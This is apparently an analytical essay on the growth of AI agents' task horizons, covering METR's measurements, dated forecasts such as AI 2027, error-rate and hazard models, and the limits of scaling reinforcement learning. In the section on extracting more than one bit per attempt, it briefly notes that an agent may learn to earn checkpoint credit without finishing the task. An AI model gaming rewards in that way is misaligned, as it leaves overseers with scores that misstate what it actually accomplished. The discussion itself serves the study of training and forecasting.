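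This is a fair answer to anyone who claims that a levelling-off must be near. But the result depends heavily on which trend the rule is applied to. The fast pace began in early 2024, less than three years ago, so the same rule gives it a more than 40% chance of ending within two years. Without other evidence, the rule is thus a decent reason to expect task length to keep growing for a good while, but a much weaker reason to expect it to keep doubling every four months.

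### Predictions with dates

Forecasts that people wrote down in advance are a better test than curves fitted afterwards, because nobody can adjust them to suit the result.

In April 2025, just after o3 came out, a METR staff member commented on LessWrong that if the horizon kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would reach 16 hours in another 12 months, and that METR's tasks could not measure anything longer. Both parts came true with Mythos Preview in May 2026. The commenter also guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks, which companies can use for RL, but only every seven months on more realistic ones. The commenter expected this pattern to break at some point, for instance when companies learned to apply RL to realistic tasks or when RL hit diminishing returns, "but I have no idea when". The fast pace has held so far on METR's tasks, but this doesn't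 contradict the prediction of a break, which had no date.

A longer forum forecast from August 2025 was more cautious. It suggested that the year's faster progress might be a single bump from o3, and predicted that the horizon would double about every 170 days until August 2027. Growth has been faster so far. Between GPT-5 and Mythos Preview, the horizon rose from about 3.5 hours to about 16, doubling roughly every four months. The 2025 lull led this forecast, like the S-curve, to underestimate later growth.

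The early-2026 essay *METR Time Horizons* expected task horizons to return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. Nearly half of that period has passed, with little sign of the slowdown so far. Mythos Preview's horizon is three times METR's January estimate for Opus 4.5, a model about half a year older. That increase is close to the fast pace.

In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes at length. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of ECI, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The result covers only one company, which Naam notes was partly catching up with its rivals. METR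 also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But a slowdown across the whole field in 2026 should have made a result like this less likely.

The essay could still prove right in 2027. Its author also pointed out that a slowdown would not undo the gains of the fast years. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, the horizon is about ten times longer than it would have been after two years of doubling every seven months.

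Toby Ord, who attributes much of the recent growth to extra run-time compute, expects appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards. Nothing measured in 2026 conflicts with his forecast, which can't be tested before 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, and its panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 can soon be checked. The institute has already said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

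### AI 2027 and faster-than-exponential growth

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025, made the boldest of the dated forecasts. It projected that each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than its predecessor, an infinite number of doublings would take only 4 / 0.1 = 40 months in total. The argument for this pattern is that long tasks require much the same skills, so a model that can manage a project of several months should not need much more to manage one of several years. However, training on very long tasks is slow, because a model may need weeks or months for a single attempt.

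Models fell short of the scenario's early forecasts. In tdo's thread, the LessWrong user β-redex pointed out that the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was only 25 minutes, and doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. Another user, Aaron Staley, wrote that the scenario needed a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, by the end of that month. The best score was then about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, so models had made roughly half the predicted gain. By the end of the year, METR's first estimate of the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 was 27 minutes, about a ninth of what the curve required.

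According to Naam's reading of METR's chart, Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026. The ninefold shortfall in task length thus became a delay of a few months, though METR's change of tasks may account for part of the catching up. By Naam's account, the curve has now reached tasks of several months and will pass a year by the end of 2027. Naam also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this from Anthropic's capability index, and although the estimate is on the generous side, it is only about a quarter of a working month. So far, the horizon has grown quickly but remained well below this curve.

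The forecasters behind the scenario now rely less on the horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), an August revision, describes "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from it. Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend should bend upwards as compute grows, and the answer can change a forecast enormously. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

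*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI was speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The calculation uses METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, and METR's guess that AI was behind perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would exist before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027.

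It is a little odd that AI's task horizons are behind the scenario's forecast while the research speed-up they were meant to produce is ahead of it. Perhaps AI can speed up research with much shorter horizons than the scenario assumed, or METR's estimate of the speed-up may be too high. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and the forecasters, who published in a hurry, say that their modelling may contain errors. The new forecast can be checked at the end of 2027, provided that companies and governments do not deliberately slow development before then.

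## How small cuts in the error rate lengthen tasks

A long task gives an agent many chances to make a mistake. If the agent makes mistakes slightly less often at each step, it can complete a much longer task. Exponential growth in task length therefore doesn't necessarily require dramatic improvements in the models. This is a good theoretical reason to think the growth could last, but it relies on assumptions that the evidence only partly supports.

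### The arithmetic of steps

Suppose that a task consists of n steps, that an agent fails each step with probability e whatever happened before, and that one failed step ruins the task. The agent then succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to one half gives the length that the agent completes half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 / e

With an error rate of 1%, n is 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles n to 138. Seven halvings in total cut the error rate to about 0.008% and raise n to about 8,800.

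Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Over those seven doublings, the success rate on a single step rises by less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.992%, while the length of a feasible task grows 128-fold. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk but drew a much gloomier conclusion, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He argued that errors compound over a long task, which is true, but the effects of improvements on each step compound too.

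METR's horizons can be converted into error rates by treating each minute of human work as one step:

| Model | 50% horizon | Success per minute | Error per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 min | 82% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | 99.93% | 0.07% |

The horizon grew 17-fold from the first model to the second and 16-fold from the second to the third. But success per minute rose by 17 percentage points in the first step and by only one percentage point in the second.

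By the same formula, the error rate has to halve every time the horizon doubles. At the 3.6-month doubling time in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, it has to fall tenfold every year. Each halving removes fewer percentage points than the last, but it isn't necessarily easier to achieve. The horizon also has a limit if some errors are impossible to remove. If an agent's error rate can never fall below 0.01% per step, perhaps because its instructions are sometimes ambiguous, the longest task it can complete half the time is about 6,900 steps.

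### Two measures of the same progress

Progress can look steady or nearly finished, depending on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) describes two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch of work. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent has a tolerable chance of finishing. The first engineer's success rate can't go above 100%, so each better model helps less than the last, but the length of the tasks the second engineer can hand over has no upper limit.

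If the horizon doubles from one hour to two, then to four, eight and 16, the step formula gives success rates on one-hour tasks of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Someone who follows only the one-hour tasks sees gains of 21, 13, 8 and 4 points and may well conclude that the techniques are becoming less effective, even though the horizon doubled each time.

Fogelson and colleagues asked a slightly different question, whether models trained on a fixed budget will eventually catch up with those of the richest companies. They prove that on a measure with an upper limit, the gap always closes in the long run, as long as everyone benefits from better hardware and methods. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of training compute, which itself grows extremely slowly. They illustrate this by comparing METR's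 trend with an imaginary budget model that starts level with GPT-4 and improves more slowly. The gap in task length, measured in hours, keeps widening, but the gap in success rate on tasks of four minutes, one hour or four hours eventually shrinks.

A benchmark score that levels off is therefore poor evidence for the exhaustion view. A rising horizon shows that the error rate has kept halving, but not what the next halving will require. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error through larger training runs alone takes about 90 times the compute, and Ord put the figure at a million times in an interview with 80,000 Hours. On either figure, larger runs can't halve the error every few months, so other techniques have to supply most of the reduction.

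### Do models really fail at a constant rate?

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so a model could fail only by carrying it out badly. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. In the first experiments, the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning first.

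All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of a faultless run by turn 15. With a constant error rate of 1%, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although the task didn't depend on any extra knowledge a larger model might have. When the models only had to look up numbers, or only had to add pairs of them, they did so almost perfectly, so the difficulty came mainly from keeping track of the total.

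Accuracy also fell as a run went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant error rate. Models might get worse as the text they have to read gets longer, or their earlier mistakes might lead them to make more. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written themselves, and varied how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. A plausible cause is that pre-training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a text full of mistakes leads it to make another.

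Making the models larger solved only the first problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors. Written reasoning solved the second problem, at least in Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through RL. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because RL rewards success rather than a likely continuation, or because the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the reasoning started fresh each turn. Merely instructing models to think step by step didn't stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy.

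Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of additions that each model could complete in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. With it, the leading models of mid-2025 did much better:

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
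| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

If the error rate is constant, as the last column assumes, all four models get at least 99.8% of steps right. A test of single additions would hardly distinguish them, yet GPT-5 could complete tasks 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could.

This is good evidence that small differences in reliability can matter a great deal, though adding up numbers is very different from repairing software. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for completing long real tasks. They also reviewed published records of failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of the failures on one benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because it takes judgment to decide which step of a real task was a mistake.

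The result could support either side of the dispute about techniques. RL-trained reasoning eliminated a source of error that larger models had not, which fits the succession view. But developers can eliminate that source only once, which could support the other side.

### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data without dividing tasks into steps. He borrowed the hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. For an agent, this is the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given that it has not failed yet, where a minute means a minute of human working time. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent has a half-life, much like a radioactive atom:

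P = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. The 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon ten times shorter. Ord calculated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, agents would take about two more years to reach the same task length with each added nine. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would take about one year. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a 50% success rate is a low bar and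 that the measure doesn't address reliability. If the half-life model is correct, it can be used to convert a 50% horizon into the horizon at a higher success rate.

Ord's curve fitted METR's results for six models about as well overall as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. It fitted the results for people less well. The people METR tested had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing their mistakes. He also offered the explanation that METR's testers differed in ability, since the success rate of a group with different half-lives falls more slowly than a single half-life predicts.

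Later analysis changed his mind about the models. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which can be written as

P = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's half-life model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the early part is less likely to fail later. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. Stronger models had lower hazards overall, but their k values were not clearly closer to the human value. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that his constant rate was probably wrong.

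Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours, but METR reports 3.1 hours. The next table compares the half-life model with a Weibull curve and the type of curve METR uses, both drawn through METR's two values.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 64-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 h | 2.4 h | 14 min | 6% |
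| Weibull, k = 0.69 | 3.1 h | 1.0 h | 2 min | 16% |
| METR's type | 3.1 h | 1.2 h | 4 min | 24% |

If the hazard falls, the agent does worse on short tasks than Ord's first model predicts, and better on long ones. The two flexible curves agree fairly well in the middle, where most of the data lie, and diverge at the ends. Hamilton found that each curve was the better fit for seven models, so the data don't favour either by much. In one of Ord's comparisons, the Weibull curve predicts a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does. He concludes that horizons at 99% reliability are "deeply uncertain", which seems right. Testing them directly would take a very large number of tasks. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the two curves at very low failure rates could require more than 10,000.

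### Why the curve can't settle the matter

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the gap between 5.2 and 3.1 hours even if Mythos Preview doesn't become more reliable as it gets further into a task. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half of METR's tasks are easy for their length and the agent has a half-life of 133 hours on them, while the other half are hard and its half-life is 4.4 hours. At 16 hours, the agent succeeds on 92% of the easy tasks and 8% of the hard ones, which averages 50%. At 3.1 hours, it succeeds on 98% and 61%, which averages 80%. The hazard appears to fall only because nearly all the successes at greater lengths come from the easy tasks. Ord warned of this effect in a footnote to his first paper.

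*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves the warning, assuming that tasks differ in difficulty and that this spread is the same at every length. If a curve of METR's type has an 80% horizon less than a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, then constant, falling and rising hazards within tasks can all produce that curve. The ratio for Mythos Preview is 0.19, so its two horizons can't be used to tell which kind of hazard it has, and measuring the same curve more precisely wouldn't help.

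Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a four-hour task as in one attempt at an eight-hour task of the same kind. The two successes are more likely than the single one if the hazard rises during a task, and less likely if it falls. This comparison still works after averaging over easy and hard tasks, because both attempts are at the same task and share its difficulty.

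Zhao applied this test to METR's public records. None of the main analyses showed a falling hazard for any model. The results pointed to a rising hazard for the five strongest models in METR's original data. In the January 2026 data, the basic analysis pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models, but the results pointed to one for none of the ten when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on. The evidence for rising hazards is therefore fairly fragile, and Zhao doesn't claim otherwise.

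The test also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent and that an eight-hour task behaves like a four-hour task that goes on for longer. Neither assumption can be checked with these data. If long tasks contain harder kinds of work, a model's hazard can appear to rise even if the model doesn't become more error-prone as it works. Zhao recommends testing agents on the same task cut off at several points. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics. However, Zhao reports having checked it personally, and the central proof follows quite directly from established results in survival statistics.

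Nguyen and Fithian found that a model mostly either can do a task or can't. This is a more basic problem with treating failures as random slips, because if slips were the main cause, a model would often succeed at one attempt and fail at the next.

The step formula can still hold in this case if e is redefined as the share of all steps in real tasks that a model can't do, however often it tries. A task with n randomly chosen steps contains none of these with probability (1 − e)^n, the same expression as before, so halving e still doubles the horizon. But halving it would take a different kind of technique. Asking the model to try again helps with slips but not with missing abilities, which require better training or better tools.

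### Recovering from mistakes

The formula also assumes that one failed step ruins the task, which is often false. A programmer who introduces a bug can run the tests, see them fail and repair it. Suppose that an agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do lasting harm. Its effective error rate is then e(1 − r), and the length it completes half the time is

n ≈ 0.69 / (e(1 − r))

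An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs none of them has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it repairs half its mistakes, it has the same chance of completing a task of 138 steps, and if it repairs 90%, about 690 steps. Raising the share of mistakes it repairs from 90% to 99% multiplies the length by ten again. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, each of these tenfold gains equals a year of growth, even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

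Several recent techniques work at least partly by cutting the error rate, including RL and scaffolds that make an agent test its work. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and programs that verify results, rather than to larger models.

Telling a model to check itself is much less effective. Sinha and colleagues instructed models to verify their previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before every new addition. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checking used up the amount of text they could read at once, and their accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, because they often made mistakes in the checking. Taking a majority vote among many parallel answers helped only slightly. Deleting old turns, so that the model could no longer see its earlier mistakes, did help. This worked because the running total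 contained everything the model needed, but on a real project the deleted text might include a decision that matters a week later.

An agent can also recover more easily when something outside the model, such as a failed test, reveals the mistake. A misunderstanding of what the customer wanted may produce no error message. If one mistake in ten leaves no sign that the agent could notice, then repairing all of the other nine lengthens tasks only tenfold. Any further growth has to come from making fewer mistakes or exposing the hidden ones.

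## How far reinforcement learning can be scaled

Reinforcement learning (RL) has removed errors that larger models alone had not, and for about two years companies could scale up RL training enormously at very little cost. How much further RL can lengthen the tasks agents complete depends on how much each new increase improves the agents and how long companies can afford such large increases. There is little public evidence on either question, and the best-known estimate relies on a handful of charts.

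### What OpenAI's charts imply

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* works out the returns to RL from graphs that OpenAI showed when it launched its reasoning models. In September 2024, OpenAI plotted o1's score on AIME, a hard maths competition for American school students, against RL compute in one graph and run-time compute in another. In both graphs the compute axis was logarithmic and the points lay on a fairly straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the run-time compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the RL compute.

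The RL line is about half as steep as the line for run-time compute, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the run-time compute or 10,000 times the RL compute. (10,000 is a round number, as the figures of 33% and 66% give about 4,000.) Ord checked this against a graph from the launch of o3, where the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000 times over the training of o1 and then o3.

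In general, multiplying RL compute by k improves performance about as much as multiplying run-time compute by the square root of k, so a tenfold increase in RL should have about the same effect as tripling run-time compute. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 did match o1's scores with about a third as many tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on SWE-bench and on a test of advanced science questions, but this is weaker support because Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and could only say that the gap would be consistent with another tenfold increase.

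Ord also argues that RL helps mainly by making long reasoning useful. Using data from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, he compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an earlier Claude model that Anthropic had probably used as its starting point. When both wrote equally long answers, the newer model scored only slightly higher. Most of its advantage came from being able to benefit from about 30 times as much reasoning. The RL training added perhaps 1% to the cost of making the model, but getting the full benefit means paying for the extra reasoning on every use.

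Ord calculates that RL would need about a million times as much compute to match the gain from one GPT generation, which he calls "breathtakingly inefficient scaling". OpenAI used about 100 times more pre-training compute for each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Andy Jones, working with board games, and Villalobos and Atkinson at Epoch AI had both estimated that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times the run-time compute. By the square-root rule, RL compute would have to increase by the square of that number. Ord estimated in November 2025 that companies had already increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training, but that the next million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. To do this with Grok 4, xAI would have to replace each of the model's 200,000 chips with five data centres.

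The million is much less certain than the 10,000, because squaring the run-time figure also squares any error in it. If matching a GPT generation took 300 times the run-time compute instead of 1,000, the RL figure would fall from a million to 90,000. Ord's practical conclusion would still hold, since even 90,000 times the RL compute would be out of reach for years, but it depends on the slope staying the same.

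### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that when a model can solve a task by reasoning for longer, extra run-time compute often improves it more efficiently than extra RL. It also agrees that RL brings new tasks within reach largely by letting models use longer outputs productively. It disagrees about how reliable the 10,000-fold figure is and how long the high running costs last.

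Epoch AI objects that Ord read slopes off a few points on charts whose axes had no numbers, and that details outsiders can't see can change such trends a lot. Ord partly answers this in the preprint with a later version of the o1 chart, on which OpenAI marked the relative amounts of compute. The marked amounts confirm the hundredfold range, though OpenAI still hasn't disclosed the absolute amounts.

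Better methods could also have made the slope steeper since then. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a tiny part of total costs, and developers have since built better and more varied tasks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), cited by Epoch AI, reports an experiment in which an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a standard RL method. If the slope doubled, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times the RL compute, instead of the 10,000 times in Ord's result. But the experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, and nobody has shown a similar improvement at their scale.

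Epoch AI argues that the cost of running AI at any given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over those eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that the decline may slow, since very small models may never make good agents. It also warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of cheap models trained to imitate expensive ones.

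This is a strong reply to the claim that the costs will persist, but it is weaker evidence that task length will keep growing. METR's trend is based on the best models, so matching last year's best model at a lower price doesn't extend it. Some of the savings, particularly those from better chips and more concise reasoning, also apply to new models. If running costs at the frontier also fell fivefold a year, a fixed budget would buy five times as much run-time compute after a year, which by Ord's rule would improve performance as much as using 25 times the RL compute.

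### Growth from a low base

RL has produced worthwhile gains, even though performance rises slowly as RL compute increases, because companies started with so little of that compute. Suppose RL uses 1% of a company's training compute, and RL compute grows 1,000-fold a year, or tenfold every four months, while total training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Month | Total training compute | RL compute | RL's share |
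|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| 6 | 224 | 32 | 14% |
| 9 | 334 | 178 | 53% |
| 10.4 | 405 | 405 | 100% |

RL compute catches up with the total after about ten months. Its growth would have to slow somewhat earlier, to at most about fivefold a year, because pre-training needs compute too. If RL began at 0.1% of the total instead of 1%, it would catch up only about five months later.

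METR's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a rough estimate of the effect on task length. On that curve, raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 20% to 80% takes four doublings of the time horizon. If METR's tasks responded to RL as AIME did, 10,000 times the RL compute would produce those four doublings, or one doubling per tenfold increase. The horizon would then double every four months if RL compute grew 1,000-fold a year, but every 17 months if it grew fivefold a year. The four-month figure is close to the measured pace, though this may be a coincidence, as competition maths is a poor stand-in for software work. Still, the estimate shows how slower growth in RL compute could cause a large slowdown even if RL kept working as well as ever.

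Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argued in 2025 that RL compute was growing quickly from a low base, and that progress might slow once it caught up with the largest training runs. OpenAI had released o3, with ten times o1's RL compute, four months after o1, while the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI calculated that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every four months, it could catch up within about a year. Suitable problems might run out before the compute did, but progress might also continue if most of it had come from better data and algorithms rather than compute.

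The amount of compute used for RL was hard to estimate even for the best-documented model. Epoch AI estimated that RL for DeepSeek's R1 used about 20% as much compute as pre-training and cost roughly $1 million. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero, a sister model that DeepSeek trained with RL alone. Nvidia and Microsoft made good reasoning models with less than 1% and less than 0.01%, respectively, but these models had first been trained on reasoning generated by other companies' models.

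Later evidence suggests that much of the easy growth is over, at least at some companies. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 appeared to show about as much compute going to RL as to pre-training. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company, which makes a popular coding tool, scaled up RL 20-fold on the same pre-trained model and used more compute for later training than had gone into pre-training. Cursor says 85% of the compute behind its newer Composer 2.5 went to additional training and RL together. But Cursor starts from models that other companies have pre-trained and released, so its figures don't show how a company that does both pre-training and RL divides its compute.

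More general evidence points the same way. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture of 20 November, likens the resources needed for post-training to those that were putting pre-training out of most researchers' reach in early 2023. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, now works mostly on RL. However, this describes one supplier's business and gives little information about compute.

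RL also costs more than pre-training for the same amount of computation, because it uses chips less efficiently. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their maximum speed during RL and 15–35% during pre-training. At the midpoints of these ranges, RL takes twice as much chip time for the same computation, so a company that split its computation evenly between the two would spend two thirds of its chip time on RL.

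Progress has not slowed on the available measures, although the low-base argument implies that it should be slowing by now if RL has nearly caught up. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. METR's horizons have also kept growing at their fast pace. Perhaps the largest developers had more room left to scale RL than outsiders thought. In January, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) still credited major gains to rising RL compute. Or perhaps better recipes and renewed progress in pre-training have made up for slower growth in RL compute. The developers' secrecy makes it impossible to tell which explanation is right, but the difference matters because, if the developers only had more room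 than expected, that room will still run out.

### What a pass or a fail can teach

RL faces another difficulty that gets worse as tasks get longer. If a scorer only marks an attempt as a pass or a fail, the result carries at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. With p as the chance of success, the average is

H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

This is a full bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds 90% of the time and 0.08 bits at 99%. An agent that succeeds on 99% of attempts therefore needs about 12 times as many attempts to learn as much as one that succeeds on half. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the attempt, so an agent gets at most one bit whether it works for a minute or a week.

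In pre-training, the model finds out after every token whether it predicted correctly, rather than getting a single pass or fail for a whole attempt. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimates that the move to RL cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. By his estimate, each token still supplies about three bits late in pre-training. Over 10,000 tokens, a typical length for an attempt at a hard maths problem, pre-training would therefore supply 30,000 times as much information as a pass or fail. Over the million tokens of an agent's attempt, the ratio would be three million. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to task length, each doubling of the horizon halves the information a developer gets per unit of compute from tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

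These are upper limits on information, and a bit about whether an agent's work succeeded is usually more useful than a bit about the wording of a stranger's online comment. RL can also improve a model with very little information. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models on 48,000 maths problems for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, or about 1.6 million attempts. If the scorer marked each attempt only right or wrong, the models received at most 1.6 million bits, or about 200 kilobytes, yet both improved at maths. The argument is a better guide to how costs rise with task length than to what RL can achieve at a given length. Ord suspects that the shortage of information mostly limits breadth, so that models get very good at what they practise and improve less at other things.

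Developers can get more than one bit out of an attempt. The simplest way is to give partial credit, such as a score from 0 to 10, which can carry up to 3.5 bits. Scoring each step separately can provide much more, up to 100 bits if a program gives a pass or fail at each of 100 checkpoints. The model can also learn roughly where it went wrong, which is probably the greater benefit. But someone has to define the checkpoints, and an agent may learn to earn credit for them without finishing the task. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly on written comments about specific mistakes partway through a task, which can carry even more information.

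Better environments also help by supplying plenty of tasks that the model fails about half the time. In one method, Cursor deletes a feature from working software, has the agent rebuild it, and scores the result with the software's existing tests. Cursor also uses earlier versions of its model to set up environments and check that they run. Khatri and colleagues drop problems on which all of a model's attempts earn the same score, because the model learns nothing from them.

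Good RL environments are expensive. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay, explains that they are difficult to build partly because RL needs tasks that thousands of copies of an agent can attempt in parallel from an identical starting point. A folder of code is easy to copy, but a real shop's website would detect and block the agents, so developers have to build imitation websites, which takes a lot of labour. The essay suggests this is one reason agents have improved more slowly at operating a computer by sight than at programming, even though a program can check the results of both. A month-long project with colleagues and customers would be far harder to imitate than a shop's website.

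### Curves that level off

OpenAI's charts show straight lines over a limited range. Khatri and colleagues set out to find where such lines bend, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 maths problems, keeping 1,000 of them back for testing. Every 100 steps, they let the model try each test problem 16 times and recorded the average pass rate. To the results they fitted the curve

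R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, R0 is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. If B is 1, the model has made 91% of its possible gain at ten times Cmid and 99% at 100 times Cmid. The last tenfold increase uses far more compute than any before it but adds only 8% of the possible gain.

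Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000. They also forecast a run of 45,000 hours on a much larger model from its first 16,000. These forecasts are useful for planning a training run, but they extend the curve by a factor of two or three, while Ord's argument is about factors of thousands.

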